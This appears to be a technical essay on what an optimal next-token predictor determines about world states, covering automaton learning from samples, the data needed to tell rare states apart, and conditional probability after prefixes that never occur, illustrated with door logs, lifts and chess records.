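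If the records stop after 1,000 moves, even this small penalty disappears. No column can be full before the 1,000th move, so all seven columns are legal at every step in the data, and the uniform guesser has exactly zero excess loss, ignoring the end of the record. The players' choices don't depend on the board until a column is full, so merging all the boards that can arise adds no loss. The rules haven't changed, but the records end before any boundary continuation is complete.

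*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some networks trained on the board game Othello also tend to group boards by their legal next moves. An exact optimum would need to distinguish boards that share the same legal next moves but differ in later ones, and there is some evidence that networks partly do this. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that one can recover the contents of an Othello square from a network's internal activity better than chance even when the square has no effect on the legal next moves, though less reliably than when it does. The paper attributes this better-than-chance recovery partly to pre-caching, in which the network computes information early because it will help with later predictions.

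### Untried continuations

A continuation that never occurs has probability zero under P, whether the rules forbid it or people just never try it. A collection of valid sequences doesn't distinguish these cases. Even a single-state automaton that accepts everything is consistent with any such collection. Narrowing down the rules requires some record of what is invalid, such as a door log that also notes failed attempts to open the door.

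Suppose someone compiles such a record without knowing whether the door starts locked or unlocked. For three prefixes it contains the following results:

| Prefix | Continuation o | Continuation Uo | Continuation Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | valid | valid | invalid |
| w | untried | valid | invalid |
| L | invalid | valid | invalid |

No result distinguishes U from w or w from L, but o distinguishes U from L. "Not yet distinguished" is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't divide prefixes into separate classes. Allowing the same continuations is transitive, which is why world states do form separate classes.

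As a result, the smallest automaton that fits the record need not be unique. It must have at least two states besides the reject state, because U and L differ. The prefix w can share a state with L, in which case the door starts locked, or with U, in which case it starts unlocked. Both automata fit every result in the table and have the same number of states, but they differ on whether anyone can open the door after w.

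Engineers met this problem early, when designing circuits whose behaviour matters only for some inputs. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) calls Paull and Unger's 1959 paper a classical treatment of these incompletely specified machines. *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines* describes a program that carried out their method, which engineers used when designing support equipment for the central computer of a Mariner spacecraft. Two states of such a machine are compatible if they give the same outputs for every input sequence that is defined for both. Larrauri and Bloem note that compatibility isn't necessarily transitive.

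Comparing prefixes in pairs may not be enough either, because merging one pair can force others to merge. Suppose a different door locks itself again after a certain number of people have walked past. In the record, someone opens it immediately after U, someone else fails to open it after Uww, and nobody tries after Uw. No recorded continuation distinguishes U from Uw. But if U and Uw shared a state, adding w to each would make Uw and Uww share a state too. All three would then share a state, but o is valid after U and invalid after Uww, so no automaton that fits the record can merge U and Uw.

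Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, call two states apart if some recorded continuation gives opposite results from them, and incompatible if no automaton that fits the record can merge them. States that are apart are always incompatible, but U and Uw are incompatible without being apart. This complication doesn't arise if one only wants to predict the next step. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* points out that the task then reduces to graph colouring, which means using as few colours as possible while giving conflicting items different colours.

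The self-locking door also shows that the smallest automaton may be wrong. That automaton has two states besides the reject state. Uw can't share a state with U, so it must share one with Uww, which means that in this automaton the door locks as soon as one person has walked past. If the door actually locks after the second person, a correct automaton needs another state, for an unlocked door that will lock after one more person walks past, but nothing in the record shows that this state is needed.

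Laumen and colleagues give an example in which the smallest automaton has half as many states as the original. The original accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of each, which takes four states. The learner's automaton must accept all these strings and reject all strings of odd length, but it may either accept or reject strings with an odd number of each letter. A two-state automaton can do this by accepting every string of even length, including ab, which the original rejects. After the learner has asked about five strings, two two-state automata still fit the answers. One of them is ruled out because it gives the wrong answer for the string bb.

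Missing entries also make the smallest machine harder to find. When an automaton is completely specified, efficient algorithms can find the smallest equivalent one by merging states that no continuation distinguishes. For incompletely specified machines, Larrauri and Bloem note that it is NP-complete to decide whether a machine of a given size is enough, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

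*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) explains why coverage matters for algorithms that learn an automaton from examples. If a learner receives every possible input, states that differ eventually appear with continuations that distinguish them, so the learner can safely merge states that remain indistinguishable. When the inputs come from a restricted source, most states remain indistinguishable, and merging them for that reason leads to errors. The paper therefore proposes an algorithm that merges two states only when it has enough positive evidence that they are the same.

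## How much data it takes to tell rare states apart

A model that is exactly optimal on the data must keep two states apart if any continuation that can occur in the data distinguishes them, however improbable it is. But developers train on a finite sample, which may not contain that continuation or may contain it too few times to show which state it depends on.

### Seeing a rare event at least once

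If an event has probability p on each of N independent occasions, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3, so it takes about 3/p occasions to see the event at least once with 95 per cent probability. Suppose one lift log in a million records a fire. A sample of a million logs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no fire, and a sample of three million has a 5 per cent chance.

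Covering many rare events takes more data. If there are 1,000 kinds of incident, each as rare as a fire, three million logs will miss about 50 of them. It takes about ten million logs to have a 95 per cent chance of including every kind.

By the same calculation, an event that hasn't happened on N occasions could still have a probability as high as about 3/N, so a million logs without a fire are compatible with a rate of three fires per million logs.

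The occasions also have to be independent. One log may contain hundreds of tokens about a fire, but they all concern the same fire, so N here is the number of logs, which is much smaller than the number of tokens.

### Why almost every long prefix is new

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the total probability of everything missing from a sample. If N₁ of the N items in a sample occur exactly once, the next item will be new with probability about N₁/N. This is because the next item is new exactly when it occurs only once in the sample enlarged to include it. Since the items are independent draws, each is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of items that occur once in the enlarged sample.

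Suppose a developer has a million documents and finds that 920,000 of them have a 50-token prefix that no other document shares. The estimate is then that 92 per cent of new documents will have a 50-token prefix that no document in the sample has.

In the door logs, where L, U and w are equally likely at every step, a particular prefix of k tokens has probability 3^(−k). A million logs contain each 10-token prefix about 17 times. But there are about 3.5 billion possible 20-token prefixes, so the first 20 tokens of another log have a 99.97 per cent chance of matching none of the million.

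Natural text is less uniform, but roughly the same arithmetic applies. If each token has 2 nats of entropy on average, a typical prefix of k tokens has a probability of about e^(−2k). A typical prefix longer than about 12 tokens would then appear less than once, on average, in ten billion documents. Templates, quotations and copies recur at much greater lengths, but most long prefixes have no exact match in the training data.

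Prefixes that do occur in the sample often occur only once, which is little better than not occurring. A model gets the lowest possible loss on the sample by predicting with certainty the one token that followed each such prefix, but in the door logs that token had a probability of only 1/3. A sample alone therefore determines almost no predictions after long prefixes. To use the data, a learner has to group prefixes and use what followed some of them to predict what follows others.

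### How many sightings separate two states

A learner that merges prefixes into groups needs enough evidence to tell which groups to keep apart. In the door example, people open the door once in a million steps when it is unlocked, and it is unlocked half the time. Openings therefore make up one token in two million, and the learner needs about six million tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

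One opening is weak evidence that the lock matters, because even if the lock had no effect on openings, the first one would come after an unlocking half the time. Five openings would all happen while the door was unlocked in only 1 of 32 cases if the lock had no effect, so seeing this is reasonable evidence that it does. Seeing five openings with 95 per cent probability takes about 18 million tokens.

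This assumes that the learner already suspects the lock. If it were choosing among 1,000 equally plausible ways of dividing the prefixes in half, about 30 would fit five openings by chance. It would need about 15 openings to make even one chance fit unlikely.

### Learning an automaton from a sample

Learning theory makes this precise for probabilistic deterministic finite automata, in which each state has a probability for every next token and for the end of the sequence. The states of the smallest such automaton for a distribution are the distribution's predictive states.

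Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, measure how far apart two states are by the probabilities they give to complete remainders, meaning everything from the current token to the end of the sequence. Two states are μ-distinguishable if at least one remainder has probabilities that differ by μ or more. Their algorithm receives a lower limit on μ for all pairs of states, along with upper limits on the number of states and on the expected length of a remainder. It then proceeds as follows:

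1. Start with a graph that has a single node for the starting state, and store a sample of sequences with it.
2. Draw a fresh sample and trace each sequence through the graph until it reaches a token for which the current node has no arrow. Collect the remainders that follow that token at that node.
3. If a collection contains at least m₀ remainders, compare their frequencies with those stored at each existing node.
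4. If no remainder's frequency differs by more than μ/2 from its frequency at some node, draw the missing arrow to that node. If every node differs by more than this, create a new one.
5. Repeat with fresh samples until no collection reaches m₀.

The threshold m₀ is large enough that, with high probability, every measured frequency is within μ/4 of the true probability. Two collections from the same state then differ by less than μ/2. For collections from different states, the true probabilities of some remainder differ by at least μ, and sampling error reduces that difference by less than μ/2, so the collections differ by more than μ/2.

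Guarantees depend on 1/μ² because the error in a measured frequency shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many remainders. Clark and Thollard's threshold is the larger of two quantities. One makes the estimated next-token probabilities accurate enough. The other is 8/μ² multiplied by a logarithm. With ten states, two tokens and 95 per cent confidence, this second quantity is about 1.5 million for μ = 0.01 and about 170 million for μ = 0.001.

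The formula can require far more data than is needed to tell a particular pair of states apart. Suppose each door log has a 10 per cent chance of ending at every step. For the door that people open once in a million steps, μ is then only 9 × 10^(−8) and m₀ exceeds 10^16, although a few openings would be enough to distinguish it from a locked door. m₀ is this large because the guarantee also covers the hardest case, in which a remainder's probabilities from the two states are both near one half and differ by μ. A locked door cannot be opened, so the amount of data needed here grows with 1/μ instead of 1/μ².

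### States that the guarantee leaves out

Some states never supply m₀ remainders. When the algorithm stops, it adds a single "ground node" for all of them and directs every missing arrow there. A lift on fire and a lift stopping at a rarely used floor could both end up in this node, however different their futures are. All of the ground node's arrows lead back to itself, so the learned automaton stays there until the log ends, even if the fire is put out and the lift returns to normal service.

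The algorithm also gives every token a small minimum probability after every prefix, which limits the loss from any one prediction. With this minimum, Clark and Thollard prove that, with high probability, the learned automaton's divergence from the true distribution, which is the excess loss per sequence, is below any chosen ε. The data required grows only polynomially with the number of states, the expected length, 1/μ and 1/ε.

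The algorithm is guaranteed to find a node only for states whose expected number of visits per sequence exceeds a threshold. For ten states, two tokens, an expected remainder of at most 20 tokens, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 nats, the formulas put this threshold at about seven visits per 100 million sequences. Even if every state below it were in the ground node, together they would add at most about 5 × 10^(−6) nats per sequence to the excess loss. The same formulas require about 10^30 sequences at each step, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the requirement grows. Practical learners may need far fewer sequences.

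The learned automaton also doesn't recover the rules, because its minimum probabilities make every string possible, including invalid ones. Clark and Thollard note that without the smoothing and the ground node, one can read the algorithm as learning a set of valid sequences from valid examples alone. Even that version could omit valid sequences that pass through rare states.

Ron, Singer and Tishby had earlier proved a similar result for automata without loops, which can't return to a state. Loops make the problem harder because a state that few sequences reach can still account for many tokens. In Clark and Thollard's counterexample, nearly every sequence is the single token a, but with a small probability r it is b followed by many repetitions of a hidden pattern. If r is one in a million, a sample of 500,000 sequences has a 61 per cent chance of containing no b. But a sequence that begins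 with b contains about a million repetitions on average, so the average over all sequences is about one repetition per sequence. Whatever the learner predicts after b, some possible pattern gives it a divergence of more than 0.05 nats per sequence. Clark and Thollard rule out such cases with their limit on the expected length from every state.

This difficulty is specific to log loss. Variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, doesn't depend on how long a rare sequence is. *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* reports that this measure allows simpler algorithms and stronger results. Variation distance also gives rare sequences little weight, so a small distance doesn't show that every state has its own node either.

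### Noisy parity and the smallest automaton

Even when all states are common and the sample is large enough, finding them may take too much computation. Suppose each sequence consists of 100 random bits and a final bit. The final bit shows whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, but it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A small automaton can generate these sequences because it only has to track the position and whether the count so far is odd or even.

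A few hundred sequences contain enough information to identify the hidden set. But there are 2^100 possible sets, and a set with one wrong position predicts the final bit no better than chance. A learner that can't find the set may as well merge the odd and even states at every position. Merging them adds 0.37 nats to the loss per sequence, or less than 0.004 nats per token.

Clark and Thollard explain that *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) uses such noisy parity functions to show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all probabilistic deterministic automata. The best known methods for learning noisy parity functions are only somewhat faster than exhaustive search. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) describes one whose running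 time is "slightly subexponential".

The limit on μ excludes this example from Clark and Thollard's guarantee. If the first bit belongs to the hidden set, the odd and even states after it determine the final bit very differently. But each possible completion of the sequence includes 99 random bits, so its probability differs between the two states by only about 10^(−30). An algorithm whose data requirement grows with 1/μ² would need more sequences than anyone could collect.

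Finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample of labelled strings is also hard. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) cites Gold's 1978 paper among those that proved it NP-hard. As with incompletely specified machines, one merger may rule out others. Clark and Thollard's algorithm avoids searching combinations of mergers because it waits until it has enough data to decide each one separately.

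### Guarantees for next-token prediction

Bhattamishra and colleagues study learners that are told, for every prefix of a valid example, whether the sequence may end there and which next tokens can lead to a valid sequence. Ordinary text doesn't include these labels, which show what the rules forbid in a way that valid examples alone can't. They prove that for any automaton with at most n states that accepts at least one string, some finite set of labeled valid examples distinguishes it from all others within that size limit.

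Finding the automaton can still be hard. Bhattamishra and colleagues show how to add a few states to an automaton so that only one next-token label is informative. Predicting that label is as hard as learning an automaton from strings labelled only valid or invalid. No efficient method for doing this exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The result applies to neural networks too, because the learner doesn't have to produce an automaton.

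The learner can then query a language model to check whether it accepts a particular string or to get continuations of any prefix. If a finite automaton describes the strings the model can generate, the learner can efficiently find an automaton that agrees with every label in a sample of the model's output.

The guarantee uses the same calculation as for a rare event. An automaton that gets some label wrong in a share ε of the model's strings fits m independent strings with a probability of at most about e^(−εm). The bound must cover every automaton the learner might have chosen, and with ten states and two tokens there are about 10^23. About 56,000 strings are enough for a 95 per cent chance that no automaton with an error rate ε above 0.001 fits them all. This error rate is an average over strings that the language model generates. The learned automaton never has more states than the smallest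 correct one, but it may have fewer if the difference between two states affects only strings the model rarely produces.

A guarantee that covers every context needs a much stronger assumption about the data. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, study a source with a hidden state and a transformer that predicts the next token from the last M tokens. They assume that every token has at least some fixed probability c, whatever the hidden state. Every window of M tokens then has a probability of at least c^M. Their main theorem for sources with limited memory requires a sample of at least

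8 c^(−M) [M ln R + ln(3/δ)]

windows, where R is the number of different tokens and δ is the permitted probability of failure. In a sample of this size, every possible window is likely to appear at least half as often as expected. With ten tokens, c = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 × 10^15 windows for M = 10 and about 4 × 10^28 for M = 20.

The assumption means that every string is supported. Any token can follow any prefix, so all prefixes share one world state, although they may belong to different predictive states.

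Akman and colleagues describe the predictor their transformer has to reproduce as a lookup table with one distribution for each window. They mention that trained transformers can interpolate to sequences absent from the training data, but their proof doesn't rely on this, because the required sample contains every window. They also prove a result for a broader class of sources, but without giving a specific sample size. In that result, the amount of data goes to infinity at each window length before the window lengthens.

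## What the right prediction is after a prefix that never occurs

Akman and colleagues assume that every string has positive probability, so their source has no unsupported prefixes. The lift and door logs have many, and after each one the formula P(a | x) = P(xa)/P(x) gives zero divided by zero. Some of these prefixes still seem to have an obvious right answer. For example, if the lift has reached the top floor, it must go down next. But we get that answer from knowing about lifts, not from P alone.

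### Why the data distribution leaves the answer open

Rewriting the formula as a product, P(xa) = P(a | x) P(x), avoids the division but still doesn't determine P(a | x) when P(x) is zero. P(xa) is then zero too, so the equation holds whatever value P(a | x) has. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, calls the conditional probability in this case "completely undetermined". The standard response is to leave it undefined.

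Measure theory, the general mathematical theory behind probability, defines conditional probability through averages instead. A function f gives the probability of token a after each prefix of a certain length if, for every set S of such prefixes,

Σ P(x) f(x) = the probability that the prefix is in S and the next token is a,

where the sum runs over the prefixes in S. The weights P(x) are the same as in the training loss. Changing f at an unsupported prefix changes neither side, so the definition fixes f only up to a null set, which is a set with total probability zero. For prefixes of a fixed length, this means that f has a unique value at every supported prefix and can have any value elsewhere.

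Myrvold discusses an old example of the same problem, due to Borel and Kolmogorov. Someone picks a point uniformly at random on the earth's surface, treated as a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, how likely is it to be closer to the equator than to a pole? Half the circle's length is closer to the equator, which suggests a probability of 0.5. But about 71 per cent of the earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point lies on some circle through the poles, which suggests 0.71.

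Both answers are limits of ordinary conditional probabilities. Conditioning on a strip of constant width around the circle gives 0.5 as the strip narrows, while conditioning on a wedge between neighbouring meridians gives 0.71. The strip and the wedge shrink to the same circle, and the uniform distribution doesn't determine which to use.

### Predictive states for infinite pasts

We can restrict a definition over finite prefixes to the supported ones, as the earlier definition of predictive states does. Computational mechanics can't do this because it compares infinite pasts, which normally all have probability zero. In the door logs, for instance, the probability of any particular stretch of tokens approaches zero as the stretch gets longer. A conditional probability fixed only up to null sets therefore has no definite value for any single past, so there is no definite answer to whether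 two particular pasts lead to the same predictions.

*Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2018) defines the probability of a continuation after an individual past as the limit, as t grows, of its probability given the last t tokens. This limit can fail to exist in two ways. If the last t tokens have probability zero for some t, the conditional probability is undefined from that t on, and the paper calls the past trivial. Otherwise the conditional probabilities are all defined but may not converge. The paper shows that the set of pasts with either problem has probability zero, and it defines predictive states only for the rest.

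One of their examples is the Even Process, which produces sequences of zeros and ones in which every run of ones between zeros has even length. A past that ends in 0, 1, 0 breaks this rule, so it is trivial and belongs to no predictive state. The same is true of any past that contains an opening in the door logs, where nobody ever opens the door. The limit supplies predictions for pasts that have probability zero only because they are infinitely long, not for pasts that contain something that never happens.

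Travers and Crutchfield also describe an approach that starts from the predictions. A g-function gives a next-token distribution after every infinite past. A stationary process is a g-measure for that function if its conditional probabilities agree with the function after almost every past. The function may therefore contain predictions that the process doesn't determine.

For finite prefixes, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* makes the same distinction between a language model, which is a distribution over finite strings, and a "sequence model", which gives a next-token distribution after every history. A neural network is a sequence model, and its predictions after prefixes that never occur are its own extension of the distribution over strings.

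### Bringing the prefix about

In the door logs, people lock the door (L), unlock it (U) or walk past (w) with equal probability, and nobody ever opens it (o). What should a model predict after Uo?

One approach is to start from the rules of the world. Opening the door doesn't lock it, so all four tokens are valid after Uo. The rules determine which tokens can come next, but their probabilities also depend on how people behave. Suppose that at each step someone locks, unlocks or walks past with equal probability, whatever happened before. If a researcher opens the door once and then leaves people to carry on as usual, L, U and w each have probability 1/3.

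This approach relies on the distinction between conditioning and intervening, which Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* illustrates with vitamin D and suntans. Conditioning on high vitamin D means checking how tanned people with high vitamin D already are, while intervening means giving people vitamin D and then checking how tanned they are. An intervention can have a definite result even if the event never happens by itself, because the prediction comes from a causal mechanism.

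But P doesn't determine the mechanism. Perhaps people behave as described until they notice that someone has opened the door, and then lock it immediately. This mechanism would produce the same logs, since nobody in them ever opens the door, but it gives L probability 1 after Uo.

An optimal model can also be wrong about what follows an intervention, even after a supported prefix. In the shop example, more people walk past during opening hours, when the door is unlocked, so an optimal model gives w a higher probability after U. If a researcher unlocks the door at midnight, no more people will walk past than on any other night. The model's prediction is therefore wrong for the researcher's experiment, although it is right for logs from the original source.

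The prefix Lo is harder still. Nobody can open a locked door, so this prefix leads to the reject state, where the rules allow nothing further. Someone would have to break the lock to produce this prefix, and the rules don't cover doors with broken locks.

For doors, lifts and board games, a short program can at least check whether a sequence is valid. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) notes that no such check is known for natural language, since it would require a grammar and a theory of meaning. The paper treats the true probability of a sentence that never occurs as an open problem, because no finite record of text can determine it.

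### Conditional probability as the starting point

Some philosophers reject the ratio as a definition of conditional probability. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that it isn't even an adequate analysis of the concept, partly because events with probability zero can still be possible. He would treat conditional probability as basic. According to *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to do this formally, in the 1930s, and Alfréd Rényi traced the idea to Keynes's work in 1921. Rényi developed his own version in the 1950s.

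A Popper function assigns a number P(A | B) to every pair of propositions, even if B has probability zero. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists its axioms, which include the product rule

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

In the door example, these axioms make the predictions after Uo consistent with one another. If L has probability 1/2 after Uo, and w has probability 1/3 after UoL, then the continuation Lw must have probability 1/6 after Uo. But the axioms don't determine the 1/2. The product rule could connect it to the rest of the logs only through the probability of Uo, which is zero, so any other probability would also satisfy the axioms.

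*Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows more generally that we can combine the ordinary probabilities from one Popper function with the probabilities conditional on null events from another on the same propositions, and the result still satisfies the axioms. We could therefore keep the ordinary probabilities from the door logs and take the probabilities conditional on null events from a function in which people always lock the door after opening it, or from one in which they always open it again.

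Myrvold accepts that one can extend conditional probability in this way, but asks anyone who does so to specify which pairs of propositions it is defined for and what its values are. Models based on counts have to do something like this in practice. *Shades of Zero* (2025) uses an "∞-gram" model, which predicts from the longest suffix of the prefix that appears in its training text. It also adds 0.1 to each count to avoid probabilities of zero. Without the added 0.1, the longest-suffix rule gives L, U and w equal probabilities after Uo, because neither Uo nor o appears in the logs and only the overall frequencies remain.

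The same rule works well for the lift whose third floor is empty. After UUU the rule falls back on UU, which is always followed by D, and D is the only movement possible from the top floor. This is partly luck, because if the building had a fourth floor that nobody visited either, the rule would still give D, although U would be valid too.

### Limits of small errors

Game theorists have a similar problem with moves that no player intends to make. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If the strategies never lead to some position, that position is off the path of play and has probability zero. A player who reaches it anyway has to decide what to do, and may need a belief about which earlier moves led there. As the game theorist Igal Milchtaich explains, Bayes' rule can't supply this belief, because play would not have reached the position if everyone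 had followed their strategies.

In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) proposed treating moves that have zero probability in equilibrium as mistakes. In *Lecture 4*, Weibull (2015) describes players who know that their hands occasionally tremble and make them choose the wrong move. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require an explicit belief at every point where a player may have to move, on or off the path of play. They allow only the beliefs that result from giving every move a positive probability, calculating beliefs by Bayes' rule, and letting the probabilities of the mistakes go to zero.

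To apply this to the door, suppose people sometimes open it by accident. Whenever it is unlocked, o has a small probability ε and the other tokens share the rest equally. After Uo, L, U and w then each have probability (1 − ε)/3, which approaches 1/3 as ε goes to zero.

Suppose instead that only inspectors open the door. They arrive with probability ε, open the unlocked door and then always lock it. After Uo, L has probability 1 for every positive ε, so its limit is also 1. In both cases the probabilities after every supported prefix approach those of the original logs. The two limits differ only after prefixes that have probability zero under the original distribution, where its conditional probabilities are undefined.

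If both accidents and inspections occur, the probability of L after Uo depends on their relative frequency. With three inspections for every accident, it is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6. If inspections have probability ε² and accidents ε, inspections become negligible as ε shrinks, and the probability of L approaches 1/3. Other ratios give every value between 1/3 and 5/6, and logs with no openings provide no evidence about the ratio.

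Small errors can even give a prediction after the invalid prefix Lo, if they include errors in the record. Suppose a clerk sometimes writes o instead of w, and sometimes fails to record an unlocking. Then the o in Lo could be a mistake for w, in which case the door is still locked. Or someone may have unlocked the door unrecorded and then opened it, which takes two unlikely events. If the mistake and each of these two events have probability ε, then for small ε the mistake is far more likely, and the door is almost certainly locked. If the mistake instead has probability ε³ and the other probabilities stay the same, the door is almost certainly unlocked.

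In games, the method does rule out some beliefs. Pimienta's *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments* describes the allowed beliefs as those that some pattern of small trembles can explain, and studies how the beliefs at different points in the game restrict one another. But there are usually many such patterns, and Milchtaich notes that the standard solution is to state the beliefs as part of the equilibrium. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that some allowed beliefs don't fit any single alternative hypothesis about how the players behave, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed.

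### When noise makes every string possible

One could reply that this doesn't matter in practice, because real text contains typing errors, corrupted files and strings that someone produced by hitting keys at random. If every string has some positive probability, however small, the ratio is always defined.

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* makes a related argument about speech recognition. Anything a person says to the machine has been used in speech, so its true probability wasn't zero, even if the speaker had just made it up. This is reasonable if the distribution covers everything people will ever say. But the distribution behind a particular training set may be much narrower, and a prompt can come from outside it.

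There are also practical reasons to give every string a positive probability. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* points out that a speech recognition system that multiplies the probability of a sentence by the probability of the sound will never choose a sentence with probability zero, however clear the recording. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes the common remedy of mixing a model of known words with a distribution that gives every possible word some probability.

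Suppose, then, that the training distribution really is such a mixture. There are four tokens, and one sequence in a million is noise, in which every token is equally likely at every step. The rest is ordinary text, which begins with a particular sequence of ten tokens with probability 10^(−12). After this prefix, the two origins compare as follows:

| Origin | Share of sequences | Probability of the prefix | Product |
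|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.999999 | 10^(−12) | 1.00 × 10^(−12) |
| Noise | 0.000001 | 4^(−10), or 9.54 × 10^(−7) | 0.95 × 10^(−12) |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sequence is noise is 0.95/(1.00 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent. The right prediction therefore weights ordinary text and noise about equally. If only one token can come next in ordinary text, it should get a probability of 0.51 + 0.49/4 = 0.63, and the other three should get 0.12 each. A model that gave that token probability 1 would predict ordinary text perfectly but have an infinite loss on this mixture.

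The probability of noise falls to 19 per cent if the next token is the expected one, and to below 0.1 per cent after five expected tokens in a row. A single unexpected token raises it to 100 per cent.

If ordinary text never begins with the prefix, the sequence is certainly noise, and all four tokens should get probability 1/4. This is true however small a share of the data is noise, because that share appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. Noise has the same effect here as small errors do in game theory, and the right prediction again depends on the type of error.

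The lift with the empty third floor is an example. Suppose that from the first floor it goes up three times out of four, that from the second it always goes down, and that the logs are long enough for us to ignore their ends. The prefix UUU could then enter the data in several ways:

| How UUU arises | Where the lift is | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Someone really visits the third floor, very rarely | Third floor | D with probability 1 |
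| A clerk writes one wrong letter, very rarely | First floor | U with probability 3/4, D with 1/4 |
| A few logs are random strings of U and D | There is no lift | U and D with probability 1/2 each |

In the second row, the correct log was either UUD or UDU, and both leave the lift on the first floor. Each row gives the optimal prediction for data in which UUU arises only in the way that row describes. But if the log is accurate, the lift is on the top floor and can only go down. A model trained on either of the other two sources would still give a move up a probability of at least one half, because that prediction minimises its training loss.

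Noise also removes the connection between probability and validity. When the data contain all valid sequences and no others, an optimal model recovers the rules because it gives positive probability to exactly the valid tokens. When noise makes the data contain every string, invalid tokens have positive probability too, so an optimal model can generate anything. Invalid tokens may still be recognizable after common prefixes, where their probabilities are tiny, but not after a prefix that arises only from noise, where valid and invalid tokens are equally likely.

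Even then, a real network may not learn the optimal prediction. The ten-token prefix in the mixture example occurs about once in 500 billion sequences, so it has almost no effect on the training loss. The network would have to use what it learned from other noisy text to recognize that the prefix may be noise.

Random characters don't make every sequence of tokens possible, either. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the tokens A, AA and B and a tokenizer that always takes the longest match. The tokenizer turns two A's in a row into the single token AA, so the token A is never followed by another A or by AA. An optimal model therefore predicts B with certainty after the token A, and more data won't change this. After two separate A tokens, the next-token distribution is undefined.

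This case has a plausible solution. The two A tokens spell the same text as AA, and that text has positive probability, so one could predict what follows the characters instead of what follows the tokens. Phan and colleagues show how to calculate such character-level predictions from a model trained on tokens. But this again adds an assumption that the distribution over token sequences doesn't contain, which is that only the spelling matters.

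### An illegal move in a chess record

Suppose the record of a chess game begins with Ra3, meaning White moves the rook from the corner to a3. This is illegal because White's own pawn is in the way. Nothing valid can follow, by the definition of a valid sequence used here.

If the training data come from a website that rejects illegal moves, the prefix also has probability zero, and neither the rules nor the data determine what comes next. If the data include records that people typed by hand, there may be a well-defined answer. Perhaps White played the knight to a3 and someone typed R instead of N. The knight is then on a3, and White may later play it to b5. Or perhaps a beginner did move the rook, the opponent objected, and White took the move back. The knight is then still on its starting square and can't reach b5 in one move.

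Suppose nine such records in ten are typing errors and the tenth is a beginner's mistake. The optimal model gives a typing error a probability of 90 per cent, because that is the share of such records that are typing errors, and predicts the next moves accordingly. In a collection of beginners' games, the proportions might be reversed, and the optimal model would then favour the beginner's mistake, although the rules of chess are the same. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more broadly that one shouldn't read the probabilities of events in the world directly from a language model's token probabilities.

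## Which theorems about perfect predictors assume full support

The data distribution doesn't determine what should follow a prefix that has zero probability, so a theorem that derives a world model from good prediction needs some condition on coverage. This condition may be part of the definition of a perfect model, or a requirement on the data or on what an agent can do. Some theorems have no such condition, but their conclusions apply only to what occurs in the data.

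### Exact prediction after every valid sequence

Vafa and colleagues build coverage into a definition. They say a model recovers the automaton when it generates exactly the valid continuations, which is equivalent to exact next-token prediction. This equivalence covers every accepting state and every sequence that leads to it. It involves neither a data distribution nor a training loss, so it doesn't by itself show that training produces such a model.

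Data that visit every state don't guarantee exact next-token prediction either. The lift log UUUDDD passes through all four floors and includes all six possible movements. But there are 10,946 valid logs of 20 movements, and the model must predict correctly after each of them, and after shorter and longer logs too. An automaton gives the same predictions after any two logs that end on the same floor, whereas a network reads the whole log and may give different predictions.

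When the data have full support, an optimal model recovers the automaton. If nobody visits the third floor, but every other movement has positive probability wherever it is possible, then by the same reasoning an optimal model recovers the automaton of a smaller building with a ground floor and two floors above it.

### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) derives facts about meaning from text probabilities. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world where x is true. In the paper's theory, speakers with different beliefs write the texts. The ideal model assigns every text its exact probability but is not given the author's beliefs.

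The first case is speakers who choose among the sentences they believe with equal probability. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if the text xy is as probable as the text xx.

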